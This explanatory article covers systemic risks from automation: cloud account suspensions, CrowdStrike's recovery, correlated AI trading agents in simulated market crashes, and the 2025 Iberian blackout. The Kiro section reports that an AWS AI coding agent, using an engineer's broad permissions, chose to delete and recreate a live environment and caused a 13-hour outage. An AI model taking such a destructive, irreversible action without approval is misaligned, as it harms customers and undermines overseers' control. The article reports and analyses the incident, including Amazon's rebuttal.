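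When Google Cloud suspends a project for breaking its terms, it shuts down running work, removes users' access and e-mails the owners, according to its published rules. If the e-mail arrives with the suspension, the customer has no chance to object beforehand. Appeals can also be slow. SSLMate, a small company that manages security certificates for websites, appealed against a suspension on a Friday, according to its founder's blog, agwa.name. On Sunday an automated e-mail told the company that Google had suspended its access completely. Google restored most of its projects on Monday, shortly after the founder's complaint reached the front page of a popular technology forum, and never explained the suspension. The timing suggests that publicity helped, though the appeal may have been about to succeed anyway.

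Google has a good reason to act quickly against abuse. Thieves who take over an account can use a great deal of computing power in an hour and leave someone else with the bill. Whether to suspend an account before a person has reviewed it depends on three quantities: p, the probability that the account is abusive; A, the harm an abusive account would do during the wait for a review; and W, the harm of wrongly suspending an honest one. Suspending at once does less harm on average only if:

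p × A > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p > W ÷ (A + W)

If A and W are both £1,000, just over 50% certainty is enough to justify suspending the account. If the account belongs to a hosting company and wrongly suspending it would cost £1 million, the threshold rises to more than 99.9%. A may also be larger for such an account, since a thief could do more with it, but even if A were £50,000, the threshold would be about 95%. A sweep that treats all accounts alike will therefore suspend too readily those that many other people depend on. Google could call a large customer before suspending its account, or block new machines while leaving existing ones running.

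Railway's customers had even less control than Railway. Those whose software ran on AWS had no contract with Google for that software and may not have known that it depended on Google. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for the design and say that Railway is removing the dependency. One customer told InfoQ's readers about an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, which could only protect against later outages.

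A backup beyond the provider's control is a more reliable defence, at least for data. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, including the copies in another Google region. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024), the fund would have lost all the data it stored with Google if it had not kept a backup with another company.

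### Kiro: an AI agent with an engineer's permissions

Companies also have to decide which of their own staff and programs can take drastic action. A dispute over Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, centred on this question. Kiro can plan and carry out a series of changes by itself.

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, an AWS AI coding tool, change an AWS system in mid-December (summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that customers lost a service for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require for such changes. A senior employee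 described two outages involving AI tools as "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. According to Amazon's statement in The Stack, the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for approval before acting unless users configure it differently. It denied that a second incident had affected AWS. The evidence for the second incident comes from employees whom the newspaper did not name.

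The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. If Kiro did choose to delete the environment, it still needed a role that allowed the deletion, and with a narrower role the attempt would have produced an error message. A role that is too broad does no harm until someone or something uses it badly. Amazon's explanation identifies the control that failed, but it doesn't show that the agent's choice was sensible.

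Inherited permissions matter because a company grants them with a particular person in mind. An engineer may have the right to delete a live system for the rare occasion when this is necessary. The company relies on the engineer to know which systems customers are using, to hesitate before a drastic step and perhaps to ask a colleague. An agent that runs under the engineer's login gets the same right, with no guarantee that it will be as cautious. It can also delete the system before the engineer notices what it is about to do.

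The usual remedy is to give the agent its own role with only the permissions its task needs. An agent correcting a setting rarely needs permission to delete the whole system. Asking the engineer to approve each action is weaker protection, because people who see many requests tend to stop reading them. The Citigroup trader dismissed 646 warnings with one click. After the December incident, Amazon made a colleague's review mandatory for access to live systems. That would help against a careless engineer as well as a careless agent, so we can't tell from it which one Amazon privately blamed.

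A similar disagreement followed a run of failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from paying for six hours. An internal document had named changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but a later version left this out. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Fortune quoted the company as saying that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". Neither dispute shows whether AI agents make such errors more often than people do, because that comparison would also require counting the changes that went well. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that AI agents make more errors.

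### When a fix can travel the same route as the fault

Central control can also speed up repair. By withdrawing its file, CrowdStrike protected every computer that connected after 05.27, without any effort by the owner. If customers had installed the file themselves, CrowdStrike would have had to warn each of them and wait for them to act. Central control also lets a security company distribute protection against a new attack within minutes, which is why CrowdStrike sent out these files so quickly.

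This defence is sound when the fix can travel the same route as the fault. Past outages suggest five conditions for that:

| Condition | An outage where it held | An outage where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged machines can still receive an update | Cloudflare, November 2025 | CrowdStrike: many computers crashed before they could download the good file |
| The route does not depend on the failed part | Google Cloud, June 2025: engineers could still switch off the faulty check | AWS: the Enactors could not apply any new plan |
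| The earlier settings or data still exist where the fix needs them | Cloudflare, November 2025: an old file was available | Cloudflare, February 2026: about 300 customers' address blocks had lost their settings |
| Whoever needs the fix controls the route | Cloudflare and Google, repairing their own networks | Railway: only Google could lift the suspension |
| The system can cope with everything restarting at once | Google's smaller regions, June 2025 | AWS's lease renewals, and Google's largest regions |

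CrowdStrike's case fell between the extremes, because a crashed computer could briefly try to fetch the good file each time it restarted. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten restarts would give a 65% chance of recovery. A computer on slow Wi-Fi might have had almost no chance, however often its owner restarted it. On 23 July, four days after the crash, CrowdStrike added the faulty file to a list of known threats, which allowed some machines with good network connections to recover automatically.

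If a share f of the damaged machines can be fixed remotely, the repair cost in the loss formula falls from n × c to (1 − f) × n × c. Central control tends to raise both f and n. Even if a remote fix had worked on 99% of the 8.5 million computers, technicians would still have had to visit 85,000.

Designers can do much to meet these conditions in advance. AWS decided to test how its lease system recovers, as well as how it copes with heavy use, and to limit how much equipment a failed health check can remove at once. CrowdStrike began to release its data files in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them, though customers who wait are protected later. It also added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of its list of inputs. If that check had been in place on 19 July, the faulty file would probably have disabled one detection rule and left the computers running,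 and CrowdStrike could have sent them a corrected file over the internet.

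## Shared models: AI agents that make the same mistake together

The computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage all ran the same program. AI agents can share a weakness even when their owners chose different products and gave them different instructions. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions by itself. Most current agents use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, and a few companies make most of the leading ones. If many agents misread the same news in the same way, they may all sell the same stock within minutes without copying one another.

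Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture". The argument goes back to *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), in which Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that a group can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaced. In an invented example, three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independently, so all three reject only 0.8% of them. Then the lenders all switch to one program that wrongly rejects 10%. Each lender now wrongly rejects half as many good applicants, but 10% of good applicants cannot borrow from any of the three.

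### How many independent judges

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Their errors have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread, and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, one agent's error tells you nothing about another's, and if ρ is 1, they rise and fall together exactly. Then:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N comes from errors specific to each agent. It shrinks as N grows, because one agent's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. The term ρσ² comes from errors the agents share, and it stays the same no matter how many agents there are.

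A crowd of correlated agents is therefore only as reliable as a smaller crowd of independent ones. The size of that smaller crowd is the effective number of independent decision-makers:

effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.48, this is 100 ÷ 48.52, or about two.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
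| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 100 | 10 | 2.1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between two agents, caps it at 100. β, the share of failures with a common cause, limits the value of backups in a similar way.

"About two" describes only how reliable the average is. It doesn't mean that the agents split into two camps, and it doesn't measure the size of their errors. If σ² is tiny, a hundred agents that always err together can still price a share well.

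### More capable models, more similar decisions

The figure of 0.48 comes from an experiment by Ross, So and colleagues (2026) in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the size of price swings and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

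They then removed the part of each model's trading that was explained by the gap between a share's true value and its price. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, buying because of the $20 gap is "corrective", since it pushes the price towards the true value. The rest, such as a habit of following trends, was "non-corrective". The variance of this non-corrective part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across more models could not reduce it below 0.010. Dividing 0.010 by 0.021 gives a correlation between models of about 0.48.

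The correlation was higher between more capable models. Ross and colleagues measured general ability with an exam-style test and with users' votes on which chatbot gave the better answer. Depending on which measure they used, ability and a shared provider together accounted for 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs of models. Having the same provider made no significant difference by itself.

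The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can shift six data points at once. Ordinary significance tests assume the pairs are independent, so they overstate how certain the result is. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. The experiment used seven, so only three pairs can have shared a provider, which is too few to show that the provider doesn't matter.

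A "non-corrective" response also isn't necessarily mistaken. Two competent analysts who read the same gloomy opinion might both sell, so the 0.48 figure reflects sound judgment as well as shared errors. Averaging five answers also removes much of each model's randomness, so single decisions by real agents would probably be less correlated.

Ross and colleagues describe their result as a "capability paradox", in which better models can make the whole system riskier. Correlation can cause this only if the shared variance, ρσ², rises, and they show only that ρ rises. A weak model with ρ = 0.2 and σ² = 0.05 has the same shared variance, 0.010, as a strong one with ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.02.

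Other research also finds that models err alike. Ross and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 models, which agreed on about 60% of their wrong answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes ten agents betting on 50 questions in a simulated market. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.7. Some of that correlation arises because any group of forecasters, including people, tends to fail together on hard questions.

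AI agents can make the same mistake without influencing each other. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models asked separately for trading signals still agreed. In Federal Reserve experiments described in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), language-model agents relied mostly on their own information and herded, or followed other traders, less than people did. That result is only partly reassuring, because less herding doesn't prevent agents from independently making the same mistake.

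### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Ross and colleagues then let language models trade a single share in a simulated market, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. Each market used only one model, and its agents received a noisy estimate of the true value.

As agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value for all three models tested. The agents' agreement did no harm here because they agreed on roughly the right answer. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average pricing error was between $1.33 and $2.10, and it was largest for the most capable model, which traded most cautiously.

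The result reversed when the shared information was misleading. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that its estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When agents made up the whole market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders. With misleading comments, only 42% to 68% of orders pushed the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with all orders when the comments were neutral.

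Ross and colleagues ran only three simulations per setting in the experiment with misleading comments and five in the earlier one. A fivefold difference is too large to blame on a few unlucky runs, though the exact multiple is uncertain. A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of shared models from that of shared information. Every agent received the same bad advice from eight sources in every round, so agents with nothing else in common might also have erred together. The experiment also didn't compare the agents with people who read the same comments.

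The agents also started with identical amounts of cash and shares. Ross and colleagues note that the agents therefore reached their limits at similar times, whichever model they used.

### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena first reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, which took about four minutes to reach a decision in one widely used design. No design both tracked where its news came from and checked that news against a second source. Seven of the designs had published code, but none had code outside the model that enforced a loss limit or a cap on holdings. One release lacked the risk-checking agent and the stop-loss that its paper described.

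The seven releases are research prototypes, and none can place an order with a broker. The review therefore shows what developers may copy, not what brokers run. The SEC rule at issue in the Knight Capital case requires US brokers to apply their own limits to the orders they send. These limits can stop one enormous order but are less likely to catch hundreds of small ones from different customers.

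To see what happens when many agents trade the same share, Wang and Saxena asked three models, made by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, what to do with a holding of 300 shares. They asked three times about each of 108 market situations, half of which included a false, unsourced report that the company was under investigation. With the report, DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time and OpenAI's sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

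Without the report, the models behaved much less alike. OpenAI's model never traded. After a 6% fall, DeepSeek's sold in 89% of cases if the holding was already losing money. Google's often bought more after a fall if it had only just acquired the shares. The models also responded differently to past hoaxes. All three sold after reading a fake company press release from 2000, but OpenAI's model nearly always held its shares after reading a false news report from 2013, usually replying that the news needed confirmation.

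Wang and Saxena then used these answers to drive hundreds of simulated agents. Each held 300 shares priced at $100 and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. Without the agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With DeepSeek agents, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs when there were 100 agents and in 92% when there were 200. With 400 agents, it caused a fall of that size in every run, whichever model they used, and the average low was almost 10% below the starting price.

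The 400 agents owned 120,000 shares between them. When a program sold the same number over ten minutes in the same market without agents, the price fell by only 2.6%. The agents lowered the price far more because their orders all arrived within about four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy.

Agents could also worsen a crash they did not start. A larger selling program, designed to resemble the flash crash of 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the simple feedback model, a feedback factor g of nearly 0.5 would have the same effect. But the result depends heavily on which AI model the agents use. The price fell by 10.8% with 400 of Google's agents and by 9.2% with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's model did not sell on price alone.

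Wang and Saxena tested three controls. The first froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the model. The second set hard limits, enforced by software outside the model, that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% and from holding more than 300 shares. The third let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

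| Controls | False headline | Ordinary selling program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking a second source prevented the headline crash but did nothing when agents were reacting to prices. The freeze worked in all three cases, but it also caused some unnecessary halts in calm markets. The pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs, because the price fell slowly enough that the pause's reference price fell with it.

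In Wang and Saxena's simulations, a loss limit protected the market when it halted each agent that reached it. When the limit instead made each agent sell its shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit.

Mixing the three models reduced the deepest fall in the 2010-sized crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, but the headline still caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. Spreading out the agents' timing helped more. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though with 600 agents it still caused one in 97%.

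These crashes happened in a thinly traded market where every agent held the same share. Selling $12 million of it over ten minutes moved the price by 2.6%. In a market ten times deeper, it took about 3,000 agents to cause a crash reliably. The simulated agents' behaviour was also based on only nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and holding. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the 17.3% figure varied only between 15.8% and 18.1%, but some of the results for Google's model ranged from no crashes to a crash in every run.

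### Shared risk rules instead of shared models

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates agents that manage whole portfolios and finds a different cause of market-wide selling. The simulation uses the returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms a view of every share, and many then apply an automatic risk rule. Half of them cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their exposure to shares after losing 15%.

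Kohli's main measure is "synchronized liquidation at risk", or SLaR. Let d be the percentage by which the agents' own trading has moved a share index away from where it would otherwise be. SLaR looks at how much d changes over five days:

SLaR = the five-day fall in d that only the worst 1% of five-day periods exceed

If agents manage 5% of the market, SLaR is 1.41%, meaning that their trading lowers the index by at least 1.41% in one five-day period out of a hundred. SLaR is 0.62% if they manage 1% of the market and 2.16% if they manage 15%, so it grows much more slowly than the share they manage.

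Kohli, like Ross and colleagues, finds that the agents' views vary little. Their views are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there are. This estimate combines the 0.48 correlation with one provider's 80.5% share of worldwide chatbot use and an assumption that 40% of the variation in agents' views is personal to each client. Perfect diversity of providers would raise the estimate only to 3.5 investors.

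Yet SLaR did not rise when the agents relied on fewer providers. An agent that comes to prefer one company buys its shares and sells others, which mostly moves money within the market. A risk rule makes an agent sell everything at once, and the same rise in volatility triggers many agents' rules. The table shows how much SLaR changed when Kohli altered one feature of the simulation at a time, and then three together.

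| Change | Effect on SLaR |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Large random variations in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A daily cap on agents' total trading when it surges | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, cap and varied settings together | −63% |

Combining varied settings with slower trading had no measurable cost for clients and cut SLaR by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Varying the settings worked best on rules that respond to volatility, and slower trading on rules that respond to losses.

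Concentration still mattered when one provider failed. Kohli made all of one provider's agents falsely pessimistic in the same way for five days. The index fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, but by 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the agents of all providers were made pessimistic, the index fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, however the agents were divided.

Several assumptions favour Kohli's conclusion. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Their views concern individual shares, so optimism about one company largely offsets pessimism about another across the index. If real models tended to become pessimistic about the whole market at once, having fewer providers would probably do more harm. Kohli also chose how many agents follow risk rules. The simulation runs in one-day steps, so it cannot produce a crash that begins and ends within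 an hour. Other investors appear only through a formula for how trades move prices, so nobody buys because shares look cheap.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 fall 8.6 percentage points deeper but the 2008 fall about 1.5 points shallower. In 2008, they sold early in the decline and began buying back before the market reached its lowest point. This suggests that the agents are dangerous mainly in fast crashes.

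### How much AI agents trade today

All of these crashes happened in simulations, and the real money that AI agents control is still modest. The best figures come from Robinhood, a US brokerage popular with small investors. It began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026, and by late September more than 150,000 had opened accounts for these agents (Robinhood, 2026). It then announced agents that customers can set up in its app without technical knowledge. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, puts the number of potential customers at about 29 million and notes that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents.

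Robinhood says that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" that often, but the tools include market data, so most of those uses may involve no trade.

Customers held more than $250 million in these accounts by late October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's earnings call. That is about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. The average account held less than $1,700, whereas each of Wang and Saxena's simulated agents held $30,000 in a single stock.

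This difference matters for their warning that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times deeper than their original one, would be only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. Those simulated agents held $45 million of one stock, equal to 18% of all the money in the real accounts. A few thousand customers could still move a small company's share price if they all owned its stock, but the accounts currently hold far too little money to crash the whole market. In Kohli's lowest scenario, agents manage 1% of the market, which would mean hundreds of billions of dollars in US shares alone.

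Robinhood's safeguards also differ from the simulated conditions. An agent can use only the money in its own account, and customers must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Approval slows the agents and staggers their orders, although a worried customer who has read the same false headline may well approve a sale. But Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model free until the end of the year and charges for the others, which gives customers a reason to choose the same model.

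Many more people use AI for advice but place their own trades. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors by the website Investing.com, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. *Unanimously Bullish* reports that after ChatGPT's launch, trading became more one-sided in shares of companies that are hard to analyse. This may be an early effect of investors relying on the same models, but it isn't proof, because much else changed in markets at the same time.

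### What data would settle the disagreement

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ross and colleagues and Wang and Saxena simulate a market with only one share, so an agent that turns pessimistic can only sell or hold. Kohli agrees that shared views cause crowding in individual shares. Wang and Saxena's worst collapses came from a rule that automatically sold after a loss, which supports Kohli's concern about synchronised rules. All three studies give reasons to doubt that using more providers would be enough.

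Kohli disagrees with Ross and colleagues about whether similar judgements could also set off market-wide selling. In Kohli's simulation, this is unlikely unless false information spreads, while Ross and colleagues see shared behaviour itself as a systemic risk. More simulations with invented investors are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, because the answer depends on which assets real agents hold and which rules they follow.

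To learn whether shared models or shared risk rules make agents sell together, researchers could use a record of agents' orders across several brokers. The record would need to show the time of each order, the model and version behind it, the information the agent had read, and whether a forecast or a risk rule had triggered it. If agents with the same model but different risk rules sold together during a sharp market fall, that would support Ross and colleagues. If agents with the same rules but different models sold together, that would support Kohli. An outage or a model update at one provider would offer another test, because it would change the behaviour of only that provider's agents.

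Nobody seems to have assembled such a record. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination between firms in a live market.

At least part of the measurement can be done without compromising privacy. Kohli shows how to estimate the effective number of decision-makers from totals alone. Each broker would rescale every client's daily net trades to have a variance of 1, then report only the sum. If N clients trade independently, the variance of the sum across all brokers is N, and if they all trade identically, it is N². The effective number is therefore N² divided by that variance. For example, if the variance were 50 million for 10,000 clients, the effective number of decision-makers would be two.

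This total would show that clients were trading alike, but not why. Brokers could help find the cause by randomly assigning default models and risk settings to new customers, then comparing how the groups trade in the next sharp fall.

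## Power grids: automatic protection that spreads a disturbance

AI agents have so far crashed markets only in simulations, but automatic devices have shut down real power grids. Grids have long contained thousands of these devices, which have many different owners and respond to the same signal within a second. Each one disconnects a line, a generator or a customer to protect it from damage. Occasionally one disconnection triggers another, and this continues until the whole grid is down, even though nearly all its equipment still works.

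### Frequency, voltage and relays

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers use at every moment. On a traditional grid, most power comes from heavy machines that spin in step with each other. Their speed sets the frequency, the number of times a second that the current completes a cycle. The normal frequency is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If customers draw more power than the generators produce, the machines slow down and the frequency falls. If customers draw less, it rises. At first it changes at this rate:

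change in frequency per second ≈ f × P ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, P is the surplus or shortfall of power, and S is the capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds their kinetic energy could supply full output.

Suppose a European grid has 30 gigawatts (GW) of generators running, its inertia constant H is 4 seconds, and 3 GW of supply disappears. The frequency falls from 50 Hz by about 0.6 Hz a second. European grids automatically start cutting off customers at 49 Hz to restore the balance, and this grid would reach that frequency in 1.6 seconds. A grid ten times as large would take 16 seconds, which gives reserve generators time to respond. This is one reason countries connect their grids.

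Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, varies from place to place. Operators control it with reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line that carries little current supplies reactive power itself, so voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded.

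Relays measure current, voltage and frequency, and open a switch, or "trip", when a reading leaves its permitted range. They must act within fractions of a second because a short circuit can quickly melt a conductor or wreck a transformer, and excess voltage can destroy insulation.

When a line trips, its current moves to the remaining lines. If k equal lines share the load and each carries a fraction u of its capacity, then after one trips:

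new loading = u × k ÷ (k − 1)

If four lines share a load equally at 70% of capacity and one trips, the other three rise to 93% and can keep running. If they start at 80%, the other three rise to 107%, and if a second line then trips, the last two rise to 160%, even though every relay has correctly protected its own line. Operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, under which a grid must withstand the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. The rule requires them to leave some capacity unused, but the grid can still fail if a common cause disables several components at once.

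### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12.33 on 28 April 2025, in a collapse driven by excess voltage. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. It affected more than 50 million people, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report of ENTSO-E's expert panel.

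In the half hour before, power and voltage had twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines in southern Spain. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the swings.

At 12.32 the voltage on Spain's main 400-kilovolt (kV) network was still below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe. Then large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they now absorbed less of it and the voltage rose further.

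| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants lose 208 MW, and local networks draw 317 MW more |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces lose another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
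| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips and the grid collapses |

The collapse came 27 seconds after the Granada trip. Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and tripped more relays. Forced sales in the crypto markets worked in a similar way, lowering prices and forcing more sales.

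The loss of about 2.5 GW of supply doesn't explain the collapse by itself, because continental Europe keeps about 3 GW of fast reserves for a sudden loss of generation. Those reserves replace missing power but could not absorb the excess reactive power in southern Spain.

The last automatic protection to act was also unsuited to excess voltage. It cut off customers in both countries as designed, but it is meant to correct a shortage of power. Cutting off customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute, notes that cutting off customers can make excess voltage worse.

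Voltage naturally rises on lightly loaded lines. In the panel's findings, automation contributed to the blackout through its settings, not through a runaway program like the one at Knight Capital. Many plants had relays that tripped at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the required delay. *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the main network near Granada was at only 417.9 kV when the transformer there tripped, because its relay responded to the voltage on the transformer's lower-voltage side. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain let its network reach 435 kV and some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage.

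Spain had too little automation in one respect. Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing for journalists, says that only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12.32. Operators had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically.

The panel could not establish why some generators tripped because fault records from Spanish companies were missing, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. Three weeks after the accident, excess voltage also led to a blackout across North Macedonia, which ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) investigates.

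### Separation and restart

Automatic disconnection also kept the blackout from spreading. Relays opened the alternating-current lines to France about two seconds after the two grids began to lose synchronism, and France lost only about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant. A grid can also split without a blackout. On 8 January 2021, a series of trips split continental Europe's grid in two, and ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* reports that operators rejoined the halves in 63 minutes without a major loss of supply.

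Restarting a dead grid is much harder, because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a "black start" at stations that can start alone, usually hydroelectric ones, then connect more generators and customers in small, balanced steps. In Spain and Portugal this began at 12.44, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. France and Morocco also sent power across the border. Attempts to restart from local stations failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from their neighbours. Telephone failures at power stations and local network companies slowed the work further.

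Portugal's transmission network was fully back at 00.22 and Spain's at about 04.00. The restart took about 15 hours, after a collapse that took 27 seconds. The CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, called the restart "swift and effective". But González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that the regulator also found that nobody had tested the whole procedure and that some stations in the plan were unavailable. Other stations filled the gap this time. The panel wants realistic black-start tests at least every three years.

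### The dispute over responsibility

The panel assigned no liability. In June 2025 the Spanish government blamed both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and power station owners. In its report, which Energymagz quotes, the government said Spain had enough capacity, but that the resources for controlling voltage "were not properly scheduled" or "did not respond as required".

Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) attributes the blackout to the generators, stating that some plants disconnected when the rules required them to stay connected and that conventional plants absorbed too little reactive power. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) maintains that the operator did not fail, and cites simulations in which the blackout does not happen when conventional plants absorb more reactive power.

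Aelec, the association of large electricity companies, replied that providing enough voltage control was the operator's job. It also accused the operator of ignoring earlier warnings, as Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports. EPRI's review, paid for by two of the largest electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, gives Aelec's position some support. It found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest of 2025, and that nobody had replaced one that became unavailable the night before. Operators also took more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning.

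The simulations support Red Eléctrica's case less than it suggests, because the extra absorption could have come from plants already running or from additional plants, and Red Eléctrica, as the operator, was responsible for scheduling the additional ones. The panel's findings are consistent with a shared failure. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time, but the rules didn't specify how quickly they should respond and set no financial penalty for falling short.

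The CNMC (2026) has opened proceedings against many companies but says the alleged breaches do not show who caused the blackout. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the CNMC had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches, by early December 2026.

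### Data centres that disconnected together in Virginia

Grids also have to cope with sudden drops in demand. On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains how two sensible rules combined to cause this.

At about 7 p.m., a device that protects a 230-kV line from lightning failed and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line within a tenth of a second. Most such faults are brief, so the line's controls were set to reconnect it automatically, with three attempts at each end. The short circuit was still there at every attempt. As a result, the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for 42 to 66 milliseconds and to between 25% and 40% of normal.

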